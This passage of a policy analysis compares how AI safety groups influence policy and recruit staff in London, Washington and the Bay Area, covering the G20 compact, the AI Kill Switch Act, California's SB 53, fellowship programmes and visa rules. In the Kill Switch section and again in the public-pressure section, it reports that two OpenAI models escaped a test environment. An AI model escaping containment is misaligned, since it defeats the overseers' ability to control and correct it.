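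Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the compact: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is used for good. AISI will propose international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

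Burnham already had the G20 plan before the letter, so the timing doesn't show that the letter caused all this. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September, and soon afterwards Burnham promised his party's conference a "new global code" for AI. He had also questioned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis about the risks the day before AISI's directors wrote to him. A cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

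Without the safety community, Burnham would probably still have sought some agreement on AI, since a new prime minister about to host the G20 needs a theme. But he might have emphasised jobs or cybercrime instead. The warning that AI could soon improve itself beyond human control reflects a long-standing concern of the safety community, and it carried more weight coming from his own officials than it would have from a campaign group. AISI therefore seems to have changed what the Prime Minister says about AI and how urgently he says it, though it is too early to know whether it has changed what companies must do.

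Burnham announced no AI bill that day, although his party had promised binding regulation. In the autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Breese cites John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating English law. Copyright owners can sue a company that trains on unlicensed material in Britain, but the law does not ban training a model.

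Narayan's point about data centres is stronger, and it is a problem for people who favour London. If nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, a British ban would prevent very little directly. ControlAI answers that a domestic ban would be a first step towards an international one. On that view, Britain is most useful as an example to other countries, and the value of a British ban depends largely on whether policymakers in Washington take notice.

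### Washington after the 99 to 1 vote

Congress's clearest decision on AI safety was not to block state regulation. In 2025 Republican leaders put a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, opposed the freeze and thanked a coalition that included 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states. Congress considered the idea again that autumn, according to the institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), but did not adopt it.

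Safety groups probably made only a small difference to the vote. State politicians dislike losing power over any subject, and the freeze would also have stopped them from protecting children and workers. The margin is a poor measure of how close the fight was, because senators often join the winning side once the outcome is clear. The vote shows that safety advocates can win in Washington when much larger groups want the same thing for other reasons.

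In 2026 members of Congress began to propose safety rules of their own. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, joined by Representative Greg Casar, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

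The Kill Switch Act resembles Sobel's amendment, which ControlAI had helped to write four months earlier. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American work, and the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation both praised the act in a statement published by Ted Lieu's office. But Leahy's praise doesn't show that ControlAI caused the bill. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began briefing anyone in Washington. The bill also came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Lieu might well have introduced something similar if ControlAI had stayed in London.

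An even clearer example of an event driving policy came in September, when senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Cruz had championed the freeze on state laws a year earlier. People with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress to act. If the sources are right, Coxon's resignation did more to start the bill than years of meetings.

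Advocates of private access can reply that Coxon's resignation gave senators a reason to act, but that they still needed advisers they knew to help them decide which models to cover and what penalties to set. Testing this would require tracing the clauses of these bills back to earlier memos and drafts, which should be possible once the staff involved are willing to talk.

### Sacramento

California's legislature could regulate frontier AI because Congress had not stopped it. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, written by Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. The law is binding, unlike anything Burnham has announced, and it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both headquartered in the state.

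Safety groups played a larger part in this law than in any of the British or federal outcomes. Outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill in California. In 2024 the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, co-sponsored Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to test their most expensive models for catastrophic risks and, two years before the Kill Switch Act, to keep the ability to shut them down. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it after heavy industry opposition. Two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, co-sponsored the milder bill that replaced it, and Anthropic endorsed that bill shortly before it passed.

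Without these groups, California would still have regulated AI in some form, since its legislators had already dealt with deepfakes and other present harms. They would have been much less likely to write a law about catastrophic risk. The law that passed mostly requires disclosure, and the leading companies had already published safety policies voluntarily, so its main effect was to make some of their promises legally binding.

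The case also suggests that a government's size matters less than whether it has authority over the companies. California is smaller than Britain, but the labs can't easily leave it, and a researcher in Berkeley can testify in Sacramento and return the same day. Supporters of the Bay Area rarely mention this advantage.

### Advice without powers

AISI has no comparable authority. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they can refuse. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A month later Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

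AISI's defenders think it gets more by being trusted than it would as a regulator. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, point to AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos models and to the International AI Safety Report. AISI brought together more than 100 experts to write that report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. They argue that this work has shaped international discussion of advanced AI. Companies might also be less willing to discuss a model's weaknesses before its release if AISI could fine them.

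They made this argument in July, two months before the White House interrupted AISI's access. Trust had brought benefits, such as the fixes to GPT-5, but only because OpenAI was willing to make them, and AISI's own directors now say that existing safety methods may not be enough. If the directors are right, a system that relies on companies' goodwill will fail when a company most wants to release a dangerous model.

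A British law could require companies to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, but an American company could delay its British release or ask the White House for help. Parliament could more easily give AISI power over models that hospitals or banks already use. AISI would then need inspectors and lawyers as well as researchers, and might lose some of the informality that attracts its staff.

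### Private briefings or public pressure

Coxon's effect on the Senate and an earlier British climate campaign both support the view that public campaigning does more than private access. In 2005 Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity, started the Big Ask, a campaign that got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. According to lgonza, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. Signing a motion is less politically risky for an MP than signing a statement about extinction, but the Big Ask won a binding national law, which ControlAI has not.

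Large campaigns can also achieve little in Parliament. In 2023 and 2024 Greenpeace knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but these led to only 10,315 emails to candidates. Similarly, ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. Briefings are clearly better for collecting signatures, producing almost one for every two meetings, compared with at best one for every 1,000 emails.

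A signature does not change the law, however, and emails from constituents may help in other ways. An MP who has heard from 50 worried constituents may be more willing to listen at a briefing, or to defy party leaders later, which is presumably why ControlAI uses both emails and briefings. In the United States, *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on the campaigning site 5 Calls, asks people to phone their representatives about the act and opens with the escape of OpenAI's models. Such public pressure works best just after an incident, while briefings can take place at any time.

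Support gathered in private can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, and 49 were left after the Conservatives lost heavily in 2024. ControlAI has recruited from several parties, which should protect it from a loss that large, but it would still have to brief hundreds of new MPs after a similar election.

### How to find out

ControlAI could test its method in Congress by picking 200 House offices at random, briefing half of them about the Kill Switch Act and leaving the other half alone for a year. At its past pace, the American team could brief 100 offices in about ten months. If 20 of the briefed members co-sponsored the bill and only ten of the others did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Members talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the unbriefed offices and make the briefings look less effective than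 they were. Running the same experiment in the House of Commons, with the same wording, would provide the missing comparison between the two countries.

Horizon could do something similar with its fellows. When two equally suitable offices want the same fellow, Horizon could choose between them by coin toss, and a researcher could then compare the AI bills and amendments each office produces.

Researchers can't run an experiment to find out whether AISI changes policy, because there is only one prime minister to advise. But the government could publish AISI's recommendations, with a reply to each within 90 days, so that outsiders could count how often ministers followed them and check whether they had already planned to. The Manchester Compact will be an early test. AISI is due to propose its standards before the Miami meeting, and G20 leaders are to meet under Britain's presidency in November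 2027. If the United States accepts duties to report incidents and admit independent inspectors, in wording close to AISI's, London's supporters will have strong evidence that a smaller country's government can influence a larger one's. An agreement that humans should stay in control, with no duties attached, would be much weaker evidence, because most AI companies would readily sign it.

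## Talent, universities and immigration rules in each city

Organisations and donors disagree about how to staff AI safety work. Some want each city to specialise in what its people already do, with the Bay Area doing engineering, Washington doing policy and London doing some of both. Others want each city to train or bring in the people it lacks, such as engineers in Washington who can test a model and former officials in Berkeley who know how Congress drafts a bill.

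The shortage of supervisors is a reason for cities to specialise. MATS, the Berkeley programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, most of them in technical safety. It concluded that the field had many promising junior researchers but too few senior ones to guide them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations hire people who need little help, and they trust references from colleagues they know. Washington, where McAleese counted the equivalent of three full-time technical staff, could hardly train a class of evaluators on its own.

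The same interviews also give a reason to train people for work their city lacks. Many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't know which federal agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch, and the interviewees thought people learned much of this only by working in government. Not all technical jobs are for researchers. Of 645 jobs that AI companies posted on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, nearly half required information security skills and 37% required research skills. Christopher Clay argues in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* that training programmes produce too many researchers and too few people for other roles. One commenter suggested a fellowship for operations staff, with a single hiring round for several organisations.

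These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can train in one city and work in another. For foreigners, though, that depends on immigration law.

### What the universities supply

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley is among the university groups closest to the safety community. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016 to study how machines could learn what people want instead of pursuing a fixed goal. Safety organisations recruit from it. The British taskforce hired from CHAI in 2023, and Adam Gleave took his doctorate there before co-founding FAR.AI. But CHAI is far smaller than Constellation, which is a short walk from campus and hosts hundreds of people a day. Most of them probably came to Berkeley for the safety community rather than the university.

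MATS sometimes supports mentors who work at Berkeley, but it is not part of the university, and its *Frequently asked questions* say that applicants won't get a student card. It began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Stanford also trains many engineers, but the AI companies want them too and can pay more.

London can draw on four large universities, counting Oxford and Cambridge. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) describes Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College as sources of "a steady stream of AI graduates" and adds that AI researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree. If so, London's safety groups gain more from someone who takes a doctorate in Britain than from a short visit by someone who studied elsewhere. But the claim is about AI in general, and most of those graduates will never work on safety.

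The universities' faculty have been at least as useful. AISI's first research director, Yarin Gal, came from Oxford. DeepMind's links go back further, since two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at University College London (UCL). Murray Shanahan joined the company in 2017 while keeping his chair at Imperial. But UCL and Imperial supply AI researchers to the whole industry, and neither has had a safety institute as prominent as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was. A university group can also close, as that institute did, or lose its leader, as David Krueger's group at Cambridge has.

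Georgetown, the home of CSET, has the strongest ties to the safety community of any university in Washington. George Washington University has Shi Feng's technical group but little else that safety organisations rely on. Most people in Washington's safety community come from elsewhere. The Horizon Fellowship advertises at universities in other states and accepts students who will graduate by summer 2027, so a young engineer at Rutgers has about the same chance of joining the fellowship as one at Georgetown.

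### The training programmes

MATS is the largest programme in Clay's data. Its summer 2026 cohort drew about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places, or 18 per place, and had about 100 mentors, according to a selection analysis by MATS (2026). These numbers suggest the field has no shortage of people wanting to enter it. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*).

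The next MATS group runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027 in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive $19,200 in total, plus travel, housing and weekday meals. Each works on a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. About 80% of fellows who apply for a six- or twelve-month extension get one, and they can spend it in Berkeley, London or Washington, or work remotely. MATS now has tracks in policy, computer security and founding organisations, which partly addresses Clay's complaint.

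Most MATS fellows have chosen Berkeley. Those who choose London usually want to be near their mentor or prefer Britain. Several other programmes have made London or Cambridge their main base:

- ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches machine-learning engineering for safety work. It runs in London.
- LASR Labs puts small teams in London to work on a technical paper with a supervisor.
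- Pivotal began in Switzerland and now runs its research fellowship in London, for both technical and governance projects.
- ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge that also covers both.

Programmes probably choose London because AISI, Google DeepMind and Apollo can supply mentors there. ARENA and LASR also already had LISA's shared office to work from. A programme in Cambridge can still orient its fellows towards the American labs. One 2025 fellow, quoted in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, said the advice there had made them focus on getting their paper in front of people at frontier companies. ERA selected the testimonials, but it's plausible that a good adviser would do this.

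A short course also needs less from its city than an employer does. ARENA needs good teachers and a room for a month, while a lab or testing institute has to persuade people to stay in the city for years.

### Where fellows come from and go

Clay's dataset for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the best public evidence on how people move between programmes. He examined the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS, and recorded which other fellowships they had done and in what order. About 21.5% had done at least one other.

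People seem to move between programmes in two largely separate streams. On the technical side, Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR (a part-time research programme), nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. On the governance side, he found 13 between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos, which trains people for European policy work. Moves between MATS and GovAI aren't among the ten most common. This separation is discouraging for anyone hoping that Berkeley's engineers will drift into Washington's policy jobs.

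ERA partly links MATS and GovAI, with six moves to or from MATS and 13 to or from GovAI. It also comes early in many careers. About 20% of its alumni did another fellowship afterwards, and fewer than 10% had done one before. Among MATS alumni, by contrast, 7% did another fellowship afterwards and 15% had done one before. Much early technical training happens online, since SPAR and AI Safety Camp are mostly remote. People can therefore try safety research from almost anywhere before choosing a city.

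Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, or 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Critics of the programmes worry about this group because they may be helping to build the systems that the others are trying to make safe. In a 2024 MATS survey, one of 72 alumni (1.4%) said they worked on AI capabilities. The lower figure isn't surprising, since people who have left the field have less reason to answer a questionnaire from MATS. But Clay made his estimate quickly and judged by eye who counted as working in safety, so the true share could easily be double or half.

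The dataset has larger gaps. It covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who Clay estimates are a third to a half of all alumni. He found 218 from MATS, while MATS claims 446. His counts of moves are also rough, since he lists only four IAPS alumni with a second fellowship but nine moves between IAPS and GovAI. The nine programmes do not include Horizon, the main route into Congress and the agencies, so the data cover Berkeley and Britain much better than Washington.

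MATS has not published outcomes by city, and its 2026 analysis combines alumni who trained in Berkeley and London. The analysis uses a survey of 123 alumni, weighted towards successful ones. Some of its figures can't be right, such as those listing 94% of one group at safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. Its counts of what people gained are easier to believe. Thirty-two mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Connections and references probably depend on the city, since a Berkeley mentor mostly knows employers in the Bay Area.

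### American visas

Foreign graduates who want to work for an American company usually need an H-1B visa, which the employer has to request. Congress allows 85,000 new ones a year for ordinary employers, including 20,000 for people with an American master's degree or doctorate. Since February 2026 the lottery for these visas has favoured high salaries. Candidates at the highest of four wage levels get four entries, while those at the lowest get one, according to Particle.news' *Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection Set for FY 2027*. This helps the frontier labs, which can pay top-level wages more easily than a non-profit or a young start-up. Employers register in March, and successful candidates can start work in October.

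The usual H-1B fees come to between $2,000 and $5,000 (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay another $100,000 for most new workers coming from abroad. A judge in Washington upheld the fee. A Massachusetts judge then struck it down in June 2026 as an unauthorised tax, and an appeals court refused in July to restore it while the government appealed (National Law Review, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds*). In September 2026 the president extended the order to September 2027, although the government still could not collect the fee.

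The administration has also proposed a more durable version in the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which would charge $103,265 for every H-1B petition that falls under the annual limit, to help pay for the immigration system. If the department finalises the rule, it will apply to petitions filed in 2027, though the law firm Ogletree (2026) expects serious legal challenges. The fee is nearly as much as the lowest salary Constellation has advertised for an entry-level job. Anthropic could easily afford it, but a ten-person research start-up might have to choose between hiring one foreign engineer and paying part of another salary.

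Universities are exempt from both the annual limit and the proposed fee, as are non-profit and government research organisations. CHAI can therefore hire a foreign researcher at any time of year, without a lottery. Non-profit status alone does not exempt a safety group, according to Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm. A group that mainly does research has a better chance of exemption than one that mainly runs offices or lobbies. Universities can hire people whom nearby start-ups can't, an advantage that supporters of the Bay Area rarely mention.

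Other visas avoid the lottery. The O-1 has no annual limit but requires extraordinary ability, so a researcher with well-known papers may qualify while a good engineer with none may not. MATS provides J-1 exchange visas for its Berkeley programme, though holders have to attend full-time. The J-1 covers only the fellowship, so a fellow who wants a permanent job in California will normally need a different visa.

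### Who can work for each government

Washington has the strictest rules. Horizon fellows must already have permission to work in the United States. A 1976 executive order reserves most permanent civil service jobs for American citizens and nationals. Only citizens can normally get a security clearance, which excludes nearly all foreigners from the NSA's programme for testing AI models. Think tanks can hire more freely, and some may qualify for the research exemption from the H-1B lottery. But a foreigner who wants to work inside government will probably have to become a citizen first.

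Britain is much more open to hiring foreigners for its testing work. AISI's *Careers* page says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical jobs have to meet civil service nationality rules, for example by being a Commonwealth citizen or having settled status. Some jobs also require security vetting. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten.

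AISI also matters because few governments hire engineers for this work. It posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs on the 80,000 Hours board in the three years to March 2026. A third of those 215 jobs called for software engineering skills, compared with 12% of the jobs at other public institutions. The board misses jobs that employers fill privately, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

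Britain also offers the Global Talent visa, which does not tie its holder to one employer. In 2025 it cost £766 plus a health charge of £1,035 a year, or about £3,900 for a three-year stay. Applicants typically waited up to eight weeks for an approved body to endorse them, then about three weeks for the visa. This wait is slow for someone with a job offer but much shorter than waiting for the American lottery.

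London is a limited fallback for MATS fellows who have trouble getting an American visa. MATS says it can probably place them in its London office, but it offers no visa support there. Fellows who have no right to stay in either country may have to take part remotely.

*Skilled and Mobile* reports a 2019 GovAI survey of 524 people with papers at two leading AI conferences. The United States was their most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. More of them cited professional opportunities than any other factor. Just under half said a country's immigration policies mattered, and about a quarter said that current difficulties with immigration were a deciding factor. They found visas a particular obstacle in the United States, Britain and Canada. The survey covered AI researchers in general and came before AISI, Anthropic and the new American fees, so it is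 a poor guide to where such people would move now, though still a reasonable one to what they care about.

### One engineer, three cities

Suppose an Indian citizen has built machine-learning systems in Bangalore for six years and wants an AI safety job in 2027. She has no American degree, no published papers and no right to work abroad.

In the Bay Area, her best chance is an offer from a frontier lab. The company would enter her in the lottery in March, probably at a high wage level, and she could start in October if she won. If the new fee had taken effect, the lab would pay it. A research non-profit that qualified for the exemption could hire her sooner, but it would have to trust someone it had never worked with. MATS could solve that problem by giving her 12 weeks in Berkeley and a mentor's reference, but it accepts only one applicant in 18. She would then need another visa to stay.

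In London, AISI could sponsor her for a technical job, though she would have to avoid posts that need vetting until she had lived in Britain for about two years. Its careers page listed no technical vacancies in late 2026, but the extra money announced in October may lead to some. Her Commonwealth citizenship would also satisfy the nationality rule for non-technical jobs, but AISI promises sponsorship only for technical ones. She could also apply to Google DeepMind or the American labs' London offices, where she could work for a frontier lab without entering the H-1B lottery.

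Washington would offer her the least. She couldn't join Horizon or test models for the NSA. IAPS lets its fellows work from home after two weeks in Washington. If she got a visa for that visit, she could learn about policy while living in Bangalore, but the fellowship wouldn't make her eligible for a federal job.

She should therefore look first at London and accept a Bay Area offer if a lab or an exempt employer makes one. The Bay Area would be easier if she already had an H-1B through a software company in San Jose, because she could move to a safety group without entering the lottery again, and the proposed fee would not apply. If she were American, Washington would have far more to offer her, because it has few engineers and its government jobs are closed to most of her foreign competitors.

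### What would settle it

Employers could begin by publishing how long each kind of job stays open in each city and why they rejected the finalists. If Washington's technical posts stay empty for six months while MATS turns away qualified Americans, donors should pay for more training places that lead to jobs in Washington. If employers reject good engineers for those posts only because the engineers don't understand government, a placement in an agency or a congressional office would help more than another research fellowship.

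MATS could also publish its results by office. A simple comparison of Berkeley and London would mislead, because fellows choose where to go. But some go to London only because an American consulate refused them a visa, which has little to do with their research ability. MATS could compare their careers with those of similar fellows who reached Berkeley. With only a few such cases a year, even across three groups, it would take a long time to collect enough for a useful comparison.

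The H-1B lottery would allow a larger test, because it picks winners by chance among people at the same wage level. Safety employers could pool the names of everyone they enter, with the candidates' consent, and check three years later what work the winners and losers were doing. If most of the losers were doing similar safety work in London, American visa rules would be depriving the Bay Area of some staff but doing very little harm to the field. If most had gone back to ordinary software jobs, a donor who paid the $103,265 for a strong candidate might be getting good value.
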